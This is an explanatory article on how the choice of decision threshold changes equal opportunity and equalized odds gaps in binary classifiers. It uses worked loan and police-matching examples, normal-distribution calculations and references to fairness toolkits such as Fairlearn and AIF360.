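# How the Decision Threshold Changes Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds in Binary Classifiers

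## Scores, thresholds and the two fairness criteria

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default, or emails that are spam and those that aren't. Most classifiers first give each case a score, where a higher score means that the positive outcome is more likely. They then give a positive decision to every case that scores at or above a cut-off, called the decision threshold. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use these systems, and researchers have long worried that they make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are two of the standard ways to check for this. Both compare error rates between groups, and error rates depend on the threshold. A model can therefore pass either check at one threshold and fail it badly at another, even though its scores are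 the same.

Scoring an example and assigning it to a class are separate steps. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain, which is a statistical problem, and choosing whether to take an umbrella, which is a decision. Two people can agree on a 40% chance of rain and still disagree about the umbrella. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does, although the model has not changed.

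### Four outcomes, three rates

Each case has one of four outcomes, depending on its actual class and the classifier's decision. A true positive is an actual positive with a positive decision, and a false negative is an actual positive with a negative one. A false positive is an actual negative with a positive decision, and a true negative is an actual negative with a negative one.

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) fills in the confusion matrix using an invented example of loan applicants, with sixty in an orange group and forty in a blue group. "Positive" means that the applicant would repay.

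| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model predicts repayment (true positive) | 28 | 8 |
| Would repay, model predicts default (false negative) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, model predicts repayment (false positive) | 8 | 4 |
| Would default, model predicts default (true negative) | 12 | 16 |

Three rates summarise each column. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives who receive a positive decision, which is 28 out of 40 (0.7) for the orange group and 8 out of 20 (0.4) for the blue. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives who receive a positive decision, which is 8 out of 20 (0.4) for orange and 4 out of 20 (0.2) for blue. The paper's running text swaps these two FPR values; the ones given here are calculated from the counts. The base rate is the share of a group that is actually positive, which is 40 out of 60 for orange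 and half for blue. The TPR and FPR change with the threshold, but the base rate does not, because it describes only the people in the group. Some authors prefer the false negative rate to the TPR. It equals 1 minus the TPR, so the difference between groups is the same size in both.

Raising the threshold can change a positive prediction to a negative one but never the reverse, so the TPR and FPR can only fall or stay the same. Both rates are 1 when the threshold is below every score and 0 when it is above every score. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves between these extremes. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, and each group has its own curve.

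### The 2016 definitions

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the two criteria their present names and definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They criticized an older standard, demographic parity, which requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. They objected that a lender could meet this standard by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other in equal proportions, and that it rules out even a perfectly accurate classifier when base rates differ between groups.

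Their remedy was to compare like with like, positives with positives and negatives with negatives. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the decision and $A$ for the group, with 1 as positive. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if $\hat{Y}$ and $A$ are independent conditional on $Y$. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision this comes to

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

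With $y=1$ the equation requires equal TPRs, and with $y=0$ it requires equal FPRs. Equal opportunity keeps only the first half:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1\}.$$

In the loan case, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan regardless of group. It does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse is not always true.

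A perfect classifier meets both criteria whatever the base rates, which Hardt and colleagues consider one of their main advantages. A useless classifier can also meet both. For example, in every group, a lender that approves everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 1, and a lender that refuses everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 0.

The paper also extends equalized odds from decisions to scores. A score satisfies it if the score is independent of the group once the true outcome is known, and every threshold on such a score yields a classifier that also satisfies equalized odds. In ROC terms, the groups are at the same point of the same curve at every threshold. Few real scores meet this condition, and for the rest, whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds depends on the threshold. (Hardt and colleagues write the rule as "score above $t$", which differs from "at or above" only for a case exactly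 on the threshold.) This section considers only a shared threshold, one cut-off for all groups, although the 2016 paper goes on to repair unfair scores with group-specific thresholds.

The literature also uses other names for these criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes equalized odds as equal opportunity plus "predictive equality" (equal FPRs), and lists "disparate mistreatment" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality" as synonyms. Garg and colleagues also use "error rate balance". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "separation" in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

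### From criteria to gaps

Two groups in real data almost never have exactly equal rates, so auditors report how far apart the rates are. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' TPRs at a given threshold. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for fairness checks, subtracts the smallest group TPR from the largest, which also works for more than two groups. The result is never negative, so it doesn't show which group has the higher TPR. When that matters, the signed gap, which is one named group's TPR minus the other's, is more informative.

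Equalized odds involves two differences, which can be combined into a single number in more than one way. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the absolute TPR gap and the absolute FPR gap, and the average odds gap is their mean. Fairlearn's equalized odds function returns the larger gap by default but can also return the mean. AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, calls the mean "average odds error". In the orange and blue loan book, the TPR gap is 0.3 and the FPR gap is 0.2, so the equalized odds gap is 0.3 and the average odds gap is 0.25.

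Measures of equal opportunity and equalized odds are common in fairness research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 26 studies that used the average odds difference or a close relative and 24 that used the equal opportunity difference. The only other family with a similar count was statistical parity, with 25.

### Who bears the error

Hardt and colleagues treat the positive outcome as the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion, although the word "positive" does not itself imply approval. A positive decision gives the person something they want, so a false negative denies them an opportunity. Equal opportunity guards against that harm falling more heavily on one group.

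In other settings the positive decision is a burden. Garg and colleagues mention predicting whether a parolee will commit a new crime, and police face search is another example. Software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the candidates whose similarity scores clear a face-match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind British police searches, uses measures similar to the TPR and the FPR. The first is the share of searches that return the right person, among searches where that person is in the database. The second is the share that return anyone above the threshold, among searches where the right person is not in the database. A false positive puts the people wrongly returned as candidates at risk, but does no direct harm to the unknown person in the photograph.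 The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer must review every possible match before anyone acts on it. This review lowers the chance that a false match leads to an investigation of the wrong person, but the police still see an innocent person's face as a possible match.

The harm a gap causes depends on what the decision does to people. When a positive prediction brings a benefit, the TPR gap shows which group's qualified members are denied it more often. When a positive prediction imposes a burden, the FPR gap shows which group is wrongly burdened more often, and equal opportunity can be the wrong criterion because it ignores false positives. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* accordingly recommends equal opportunity where a missed positive is much more harmful than an extra false positive, and equalized odds where the two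 matter about equally.

Many lenders build models that predict default, so "positive" means the bad outcome, which the textbook chapter *Classification* calls a frequent source of confusion. In such a model, a false positive is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, so the harm that Hardt and colleagues had in mind is measured by the FPR. An auditor who computes the TPR gap out of habit will instead measure how evenly the model catches defaulters.

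Checking either criterion also requires knowing who was actually positive. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so Garg and colleagues have to assume what would happen if everyone got a loan. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the gaps will be biased too.

### Four scores and five thresholds

A small example shows how much the threshold matters. Groups A and B each have 100 people. In group A, 50 people score 0.9 and 50 score 0.1. In group B, 50 score 0.6 and 50 score 0.4. Every score is the exact probability of being positive, so 45 of the high scorers and 5 of the low scorers in group A are positive, compared with 30 and 20 in group B. Both groups have a base rate of 50%.

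Scores like these are calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies, so 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 are positive. *Classification* writes the condition as $\Pr\{Y=1 \mid R=r\}=r$ for every value $r$ of the score $R$, and notes that it describes the set of people who share a score, not each individual. In the example, the condition holds within each group separately, which is a stronger property. The groups differ only in that the scores separate positives from negatives well in A and poorly in B.

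Put the threshold at 0.5. The 50 high scorers in each group get a positive decision.

| At threshold 0.5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 30 |
| False negatives | 5 | 20 |
| False positives | 5 | 20 |
| True negatives | 45 | 30 |

Group A has a TPR of 45/50 = 0.9 and an FPR of 5/50 = 0.1. Group B has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. The TPR and FPR gaps are both 0.3 in absolute value, so the equalized odds gap is also 0.3. The results for four other thresholds follow, with both signed gaps calculated as A minus B.

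| Threshold | TPR, A | FPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, B | TPR gap | FPR gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five rows cover every possible threshold, because a rate can change only when the threshold passes one of the four scores. For example, thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 give the same rates as 0.5.

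At a threshold of 0.3, everyone in group B gets a yes, including all 50 of its negatives, while only 5 of A's 50 negatives do. At 0.7, nobody in group B gets a yes, while 45 of A's 50 positives do. The equalized odds gap is 0.9 at both thresholds, but their effects on group B are opposite. If the decision is a loan, 0.7 refuses every creditworthy person in group B, whereas 0.3 refuses none of them. If the decision is a police match, 0.3 is much worse, since it flags every innocent person in B and one in ten in A. The equal opportunity gap differs between the two thresholds. It is 0.1 at the 0.3 threshold, with B slightly ahead, and 0.9 at the 0.7 threshold, with A far ahead.

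As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in this invented example, the FPR gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1 in absolute terms, while the TPR gap grows from 0.1 to 0.9. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found a similar pattern in a trained model, where the FPR gap approached zero at high thresholds and the false negative gap approached one. An auditor who checked only false positives would have judged the model nearly fair at those thresholds, even though the false negative gap was close to its maximum.

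AIF360 has a second measure, the "average odds difference", which averages the two signed differences. At a threshold of 0.5 these are +0.3 and −0.3, so the average is 0. According to the toolkit's documentation, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds, but here a positive in B is four times as likely as one in A to be refused (0.4 against 0.1), and a negative in B is four times as likely to be accepted. One of Fairlearn's maintainers objected to this cancelling in the discussion of *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, the change that gave Fairlearn its mean option. Fairlearn averages the absolute values instead, which gives a gap of 0.3 at this threshold.

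### Why 0.5 is the usual setting

Of the five rows, an auditor is most likely to see the 0.5 row. Scikit-learn's standard prediction function is hard-coded to return the positive class when the estimated probability is greater than 0.5.

A threshold of 0.5 suits scores that are calibrated and errors that are equally bad. If a person's true probability of being positive is $p$, a yes is wrong with probability $1-p$ and a no is wrong with probability $p$, so yes is less likely to be wrong exactly when $p$ is above one half. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness in model training, gives this reason for adopting 0.5. The scores in the four-score example are calibrated by construction. At 0.5 the classifier makes 10 mistakes in group A and 40 in group B, 50 in all. At 0.3 or 0.7 it makes 60, and at 0.05 or 0.95, where the equalized odds gap vanishes, it makes 100, or one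 for every two people.

The assumption that both kinds of error are equally serious often fails. The scikit-learn manual calls its default threshold of 0.5 "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives the example of doctors looking for tumours, who would rather order some unnecessary tests than miss a cancer and so want a much lower threshold. In another example, an insurer's costs push the best threshold down to about 0.02. Google warns against using 0.5 when one error is more serious than the other or when positives are rare. Rarity alone does not change the best threshold for a calibrated score, but it can mean that hardly any cases reach 0.5, so the classifier may predict no positives at all and be useless despite its high accuracy.

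Fairness tools do little to draw attention to the choice of threshold. The R function *eval_eq_opp*, which checks equal opportunity by comparing false negative rates, takes probabilities and applies a cut-off of 0.5 unless the user sets another. Fairlearn's functions take yes-or-no decisions, so the threshold has already been chosen before the measurement starts. With the defaults in place, either tool reports a gap of 0.3 on the four-score example, a third of the equalized odds gap at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7.

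## Why the equal opportunity gap rises and falls as the threshold moves

In the four-score example, the absolute equal opportunity gap is 0.1 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.9 at 0.7, and it vanishes at both extremes. To see why, it helps to treat the gap as a function of the threshold. Write $\mathrm{TPR}_A(t)$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_B(t)$ for the two groups' true positive rates at the threshold $t$. The signed gap is

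$$D(t) = \mathrm{TPR}_A(t) - \mathrm{TPR}_B(t).$$

$D(t)$ is above zero where A's positives get a yes more often and below zero where B's do. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity at exactly the thresholds where $D(t) = 0$. The absolute gap is $|D(t)|$. Only actual positives count towards $D$, so neither the base rates nor the scores of the negatives affect it. (The FPR gap follows the same rules, with negatives in place of positives.)

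### Zero at both ends

Both TPRs are 1 when the threshold is below every score and 0 when it is above every score, so $D$ is zero at both ends.

The gap $D$ is zero at both the lowest and highest thresholds, so it is either zero at every threshold or it moves away from zero and comes back. A stricter threshold can therefore make a model fairer, or less fair, by the equal opportunity standard over some range of thresholds, but not over all of them. If an auditor tries 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and finds that the gap shrinks each time, there must be a range below 0.5 where the gap grows as the threshold rises.

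### Whose positives the threshold passes

When the threshold rises past a score, the classifier starts labeling the actual positives with that score as negative. Their group's TPR drops, which lowers $D$ if the group is A and raises it if the group is B. The four-score example, in which each group has 50 positives, has four such steps.

| Threshold rises past | Positives who lose their yes | Change in $D$ | $D$ afterwards |
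|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of A's 50 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 20 of B's 50 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 30 of B's 50 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.9 | 45 of A's 50 | −0.9 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the gap jumps from −0.1 to +0.3, skipping zero. No shared threshold gives these two groups equal true positive rates, except the useless ones that accept everyone or no one.

With many different scores the steps blur into a smooth curve, and the same bookkeeping works with densities. Let $f_A$ be the density of scores among A's positives, which is the curve whose area over any interval equals the share of A's positives with scores in that interval. Raising the threshold from $t$ by a tiny amount $dt$ takes the yes away from a share $f_A(t)\,dt$ of A's positives and a share $f_B(t)\,dt$ of B's. The slope of the gap is therefore

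$$D'(t) = f_B(t) - f_A(t).$$

Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, a paper on training models whose fairness survives a change of threshold, use the same relationship in integral form. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$D(t) = \int_t^1 \big(f_A(s) - f_B(s)\big)\,ds,$$

which is the difference between the areas under the two density curves to the right of the threshold. Differentiating it gives the slope above.

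$D$ rises wherever B's positives are more concentrated around the threshold than A's, and falls wherever A's are more concentrated. It changes direction where the two density curves cross. If the curves touch without crossing, $D$ levels off there and then continues in the same direction. The gap changes fastest where the densities differ most, and it is widest at a threshold where they are equal.

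The integral also limits the gap near the ends. Suppose the two densities never differ by more than some number $\varepsilon$. The area to the right of $t$ has width $1-t$, so the gap cannot exceed $\varepsilon(1-t)$. The same argument on the left gives $\varepsilon t$, and so

$$|D(t)| \le \varepsilon \cdot \min\{t,\, 1-t\}.$$

Chen and Wu derive this limit for the average odds gap, but their steps also work for the TPR part alone. The limit is loosest at a threshold of 0.5, although the gap is not necessarily largest there. If most positives score above 0.8, $D$ changes mostly at thresholds above 0.8.

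### A shift in scores gives one peak

Suppose that the scores of A's positives follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and those of B's positives follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. These are raw scores, which many models produce before converting them to numbers between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | TPR, A | TPR, B | $D(t)$ | Slope of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
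| 0 | 0.977 | 0.933 | 0.044 | +0.076 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.150 | +0.110 |
| 1.75 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.150 | −0.110 |
| 3.5 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.044 | −0.076 |

(The columns are rounded separately.) To find the peak, compare the densities. The logarithm of their ratio simplifies to

$$\ln\frac{f_A(t)}{f_B(t)} = \frac{t - 1.75}{2},$$

which is negative below 1.75 and positive above it. The curves cross once, halfway between the two means, so $D$ climbs to a single peak at 1.75 and then declines. Its height there is $\Phi(0.25) - \Phi(-0.25) = 0.197$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. In general, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations gives a peak of $2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$.

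*Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, a simulation study of medical tests, contains almost the same calculation. Test results have a mean of 100 in healthy patients and 105.05 in diseased patients, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so the means are about half a standard deviation apart. The shares of the two groups above the threshold differ most at the midpoint, 102.53, where the difference is 0.2. When the diseased mean is 125.63, the largest difference is 0.8.

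The threshold where the gap peaks, 1.75, depends on the scale of the scores, but the height of the peak does not. If the model converts its raw scores to numbers between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic function, the peak moves to a threshold of about 0.85 and is still 0.197. Any conversion that keeps people in the same order leaves the height unchanged, because each old threshold has a new one that selects the same people.

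The shrinking gap on either side of the peak can also be misleading. At a threshold of 3.5, the gap is only 0.044, but A's positives are almost three times as likely as B's to be accepted (6.7% against 2.3%). At a threshold of 0, the gap is also 0.044, and B's positives are almost three times as likely as A's to be missed. The gap approaches zero at very high thresholds because few positives are accepted, and at very low thresholds because few are missed, but the ratio between the groups' rates keeps growing.

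### The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

Statisticians had a name for the height of the highest peak long before anyone applied it to fairness. Write $F_A(t)$ for the share of A's positives who score below $t$. Then $\mathrm{TPR}_A(t) = 1 - F_A(t)$, the 1s cancel, and $D(t) = F_B(t) - F_A(t)$. The largest absolute gap is

$$\max_t |D(t)| = \max_t |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|,$$

the greatest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution curves. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed the test that uses it in the 1930s, and one version of that test checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Here the two samples are the scores of A's positives and the scores of B's positives.

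*Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) defines a "Kolmogorov–Smirnov fairness measure", which it credits to a 2019 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. The measure is the largest difference between two groups' distributions over all thresholds and, when there are more than two groups, over all pairs of groups. It measures demographic parity because it compares everyone in each group. Restricting both distributions to actual positives makes it measure equal opportunity instead.

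The distance is an upper limit on the equal opportunity gap, and the gap reaches that limit or comes arbitrarily close to it at some threshold. In the shift example the distance is 0.197, so the gap at a lender's chosen threshold could be anywhere from zero to 0.197. A gap measured at one threshold shows only that the distance is at least that large. If the distance is zero, the two distributions are identical and the gap is zero at every threshold. For positives, Chen and Wu call this condition "threshold invariant".

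Medical researchers compute the same quantity when they choose a cut-off for a diagnostic test. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* defines that index as the largest value, over all cut-offs, of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is 1 minus the FPR, so the Youden index is the largest difference between the share of diseased people and the share of healthy people who test positive. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) describes it as the greatest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. Doctors want a high value because the test is meant to separate the sick from the healthy. When the two populations are the qualified members of two groups, a high value means that the score separates people who ought to be treated alike.

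### A difference in spread gives two peaks

Now suppose that both groups' positives have the same mean score, $m$, but A's have a standard deviation of 1 and B's have one of 2. B's positives then have more very low scores and more very high ones.

| Threshold | TPR, A | TPR, B | $D(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m - 3$ | 0.999 | 0.933 | +0.065 |
| $m - 1.36$ | 0.913 | 0.752 | +0.161 |
| $m - 0.5$ | 0.691 | 0.599 | +0.093 |
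| $m$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $m + 0.5$ | 0.309 | 0.401 | −0.093 |
| $m + 1.36$ | 0.087 | 0.248 | −0.161 |
| $m + 3$ | 0.001 | 0.067 | −0.065 |

A low threshold rejects only low scorers, who include a larger share of B's positives than of A's, so A has the higher true positive rate. A high threshold accepts only top scorers, who also include a larger share of B's positives, so B has the higher rate. At $m$, exactly half of each group's positives are accepted, so the gap is zero.

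The density rule gives the positions of the peaks. Put $x = t - m$. The two densities are equal when

$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-x^2/8}, \quad\text{so}\quad x^2 = \tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2 \quad\text{and}\quad x \approx \pm 1.36.$$

The signed gap has one maximum and one minimum, equal in magnitude. The absolute gap therefore has two peaks of 0.161 and falls to zero between them, at $m$.

An auditor who tested this model only at $m$ would find perfect equal opportunity, but the gap changes fastest there because the densities differ most. Moving the threshold half a unit in either direction opens a gap of 0.093, and the direction determines which group has the lower true positive rate. At its peak in the shift example, the gap is large but steady, changing by less than 0.01 when the threshold moves from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2. A zero gap at one threshold may therefore be a crossing point, with large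 gaps of opposite sign on either side. Measuring the signed gap slightly above and below that threshold is enough to distinguish a crossing point from a gap that stays near zero over a whole range.

Equal averages do not prevent this. The online textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* lists a condition called "balance for the positive class", which requires each group's positives to have the same average score, and describes balance for the positive and negative classes as a continuous version of equalized odds. The spread example meets the condition for positives exactly and still has gaps of 0.161. There is a general reason. The total signed area under $D$ equals the difference between the two average scores:

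$$\int D(t)\,dt = \text{(mean score of A's positives)} - \text{(mean score of B's positives)}.$$

In the shift example this area is 0.5. When the averages are equal, the area is zero, so the regions where A has the higher true positive rate must cancel out those where B does. Unless the two distributions are identical, A therefore has the higher rate at some thresholds and B at others.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives a lending example in which the gap closes and then reopens in the other direction as the threshold rises. The creditworthy applicants in group 1 all score at least 0.5, and their scores are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1. Most creditworthy applicants in group 0 score above 0.8, but some have low scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank misses some creditworthy applicants in group 0 and none in group 1. At 0.72 it misses 20%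 in each group, and at 0.85 it misses 30% in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

The bank in this example may want a threshold other than 0.72, the fair point. At 0.72 it accepts about a quarter of the applicants who would default, which may be more than it can afford, and a more cautious bank would set the threshold higher. Vogel and colleagues point out that a bank's appetite for risk can change, so the people who build the score may not know which threshold the bank will use. The score also passes a common overall check, equal areas under the two groups' ROC curves, which means that a creditworthy applicant from either group is equally likely to outrank an applicant who would default. But equal areas guarantee only that the two curves meet somewhere, which in this example is at 0.72.

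Chen and Wu found that a model trained to be fair can still be just as sensitive to the threshold. They used data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. The average odds gap of an ordinary model varied by 0.123 over that range. A model that an earlier method had trained to satisfy equalized odds had a smaller gap at the default threshold (0.120 against 0.188), but its gap varied by 0.154. One of their remedies matches the mean and variance of the groups' raw scores, separately for positives and negatives. If the scores are normal, this removes both the shift and the difference in spread between the groups.

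### Both at once, and more than two peaks

Real groups usually differ in both average and spread. If A's positives still have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, but B's have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5, the signed gap rises to 0.211 at a threshold of about 1.05, crosses zero at exactly 3, and reaches −0.027 at about 3.75. A's true positive rate is therefore higher at thresholds below 3, and B's is slightly higher above 3. Two normal densities with different standard deviations always cross at two points, so the signed gap always turns twice and changes sign once in between. It has a single peak, as in the shift example, only when the spreads match exactly. When they differ, one of the two peaks is often too small to notice in practice.

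When each group's scores follow a normal distribution, $D$ can turn at most twice. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that a weighted sum of $L$ normal density curves, with positive or negative weights, changes sign at most $2(L-1)$ times. The slope of $D$ is one normal density minus another, so $L$ is 2 and the slope changes sign at most twice. Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, use an earlier version of the result that requires all the variances to be different, so it does not cover the shift example.

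The positives in a group are often a mixture of subgroups, such as borrowers with long and short credit histories, and each subgroup adds a curve to the sum. If both groups have two normal subgroups, $L$ is 4 and $D$ can turn up to six times. Few mixtures come near that limit, but a gap with three peaks is easy to produce. Suppose 30% of A's positives have scores centred on 1 and 70% on 5, while 60% of B's have scores centred on 3 and 40% on 7, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every subgroup. As the threshold rises, it passes A's lower subgroup, then B's lower, A's upper and B's upper. B's true positive rate is higher than A's by 0.28 at a threshold of about 1.9, A's is higher by 0.27 at about 4, and B's is higher by 0.38 at about 6.1.

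Mixtures can also produce a two-peaked gap in which the same group always has the higher true positive rate. This happens if the four centres stay the same but A's positives are split evenly between its two subgroups and B's are split 30% and 70%. B's lead is 0.48 near a threshold of 2, 0.22 near 4, and 0.67 near 6. The dip between the peaks is not a crossing point, so an auditor who looks only at the absolute gap has to check whether it reaches zero.

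Papers use "bimodal" both for a gap with two peaks and for a score distribution with two peaks, but neither implies the other. In the spread example, each group's positives have a single-peaked bell curve, but the gap has two peaks. Score distributions with two peaks can also produce a gap with only one. Suppose both groups' positives have subgroups centred on 1 and 5, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's positives are split equally between the subgroups, while 70% of B's are in the lower one. Both score distributions have two peaks, but their densities cross only once, at about 3, so the gap has one peak of 0.2.

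## Why the equalized odds gap can have two peaks

When one group's scores are simply a little lower than the other's, the equal opportunity gap has a single peak. The equalized odds gap can still have two, because it combines the TPR gap and the FPR gap. The TPR gap depends only on the scores of actual positives, and the FPR gap depends only on the scores of actual negatives. Both gaps are zero at the lowest and highest thresholds, but they usually peak at different thresholds in between.

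In a useful model, most negatives score low and most positives score high. A low threshold falls in the middle of the negatives' scores, so any difference between the groups' negatives shows up in the FPRs. Nearly all positives score above it, so both TPRs are close to 1 and hardly differ. A high threshold falls among the positives' scores, so differences between the groups' positives show up in the TPRs, while both FPRs are close to 0 because nearly all negatives score below it.

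### The shift example with negatives added

In the shift example, the raw scores of A's positives have a mean of 2 and those of B's positives a mean of 1.5. Now give A's negatives a mean of 0 and B's negatives a mean of −0.5, again with normal distributions and a standard deviation of 1. Group B then scores half a unit lower than group A among positives and negatives alike. The two signed gaps, A minus B, are

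$$\text{TPR gap} = \Phi(t-1.5) - \Phi(t-2), \qquad \text{FPR gap} = \Phi(t+0.5) - \Phi(t).$$

The FPR gap and the TPR gap trace the same curve over the threshold, with the FPR gap shifted two units to the left. Both peak at 0.197, the FPR gap at a threshold of −0.25 and the TPR gap at 1.75.

| Threshold | FPR, A | FPR, B | FPR gap | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | Equalized odds gap | Average odds gap |
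|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.933 | 0.841 | 0.092 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| −0.25 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.197 | 0.113 |
| 0.25 | 0.401 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.960 | 0.894 | 0.066 | 0.175 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 0.227 | 0.106 | 0.121 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 1.25 | 0.106 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.773 | 0.599 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.120 |
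| 1.75 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.046 |

(Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.001 from the rates beside them.)

As the threshold increases, the equalized odds gap rises to 0.197, falls to 0.121 at a threshold of 0.75, and rises to 0.197 again. The average odds gap, calculated from the same scores and the same people, has its only peak at 0.75. A lender looking for the fairest threshold between −0.25 and 1.75 would therefore choose 0.75 based on the equalized odds gap, but either end of the range based on the average odds gap.

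The dip at 0.75 does not reach zero. In the earlier example where the groups differed in spread, the TPR gap fell to zero between its peaks because the group with the higher TPR changed. The equalized odds gap is zero only if the TPR gap and the FPR gap are both zero at the same threshold, which need not happen. In the shift example, neither is zero at any finite threshold.

The usual threshold of 0.5 can land exactly in the dip. Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each group is positive, and the lender converts raw scores into probabilities that are calibrated for the two groups together. By symmetry, a raw score of 0.75 becomes a probability of 0.5, and the two peaks move to about 0.13 and 0.87. An auditor who measured the equalized odds gap only at 0.5 would find the smallest value anywhere between the peaks. Trying every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would show a valley, with a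 gap of about 0.17 at both ends, and would miss both peaks. (The probabilities are not calibrated within each group. At a score of 0.5, about 38% of people in A are positive and about 62% in B.)

### When each measure has two peaks

The equalized odds gap is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. It has two peaks if these gaps each have one peak, at different thresholds, and each is the larger gap at its own peak. Between the peaks, one gap falls while the other rises, so the equalized odds gap dips where they cross. If one gap is smaller than the other at its own peak, that peak doesn't appear in the equalized odds gap. For example, if the mean of B's negatives were only 0.05 below A's instead of 0.5, the FPR gap would peak at 0.020, near a threshold of 0. The TPR gap there is 0.042, so the equalized odds gap would have just one peak, at a threshold of 1.75.

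The average odds gap adds the two curves, which fills in the valley between them. Each curve in the shift example is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of two equal bell curves has a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The exact limit here is about 2.02. The distance between each group's positives and negatives is 2, just under that limit, so the average odds gap is very flat around 0.75. The next table keeps the half-unit shift between groups and changes only the distance between positives and negatives.

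| Distance between positives and negatives | Equalized odds gap at its peaks | Equalized odds gap halfway | Average odds gap at its peak or peaks | Average odds gap halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.175 (one peak) | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.121 | 0.121 (one peak) | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.066 | 0.100 (two peaks) | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.028 | 0.099 (two peaks) | 0.028 |

A greater distance means a more accurate model and a deeper, wider valley, which fits Hardt and colleagues' observation that a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. But the peaks stay just as high, so a very accurate model can still have an equalized odds gap of 0.197 if its threshold is too low or too high.

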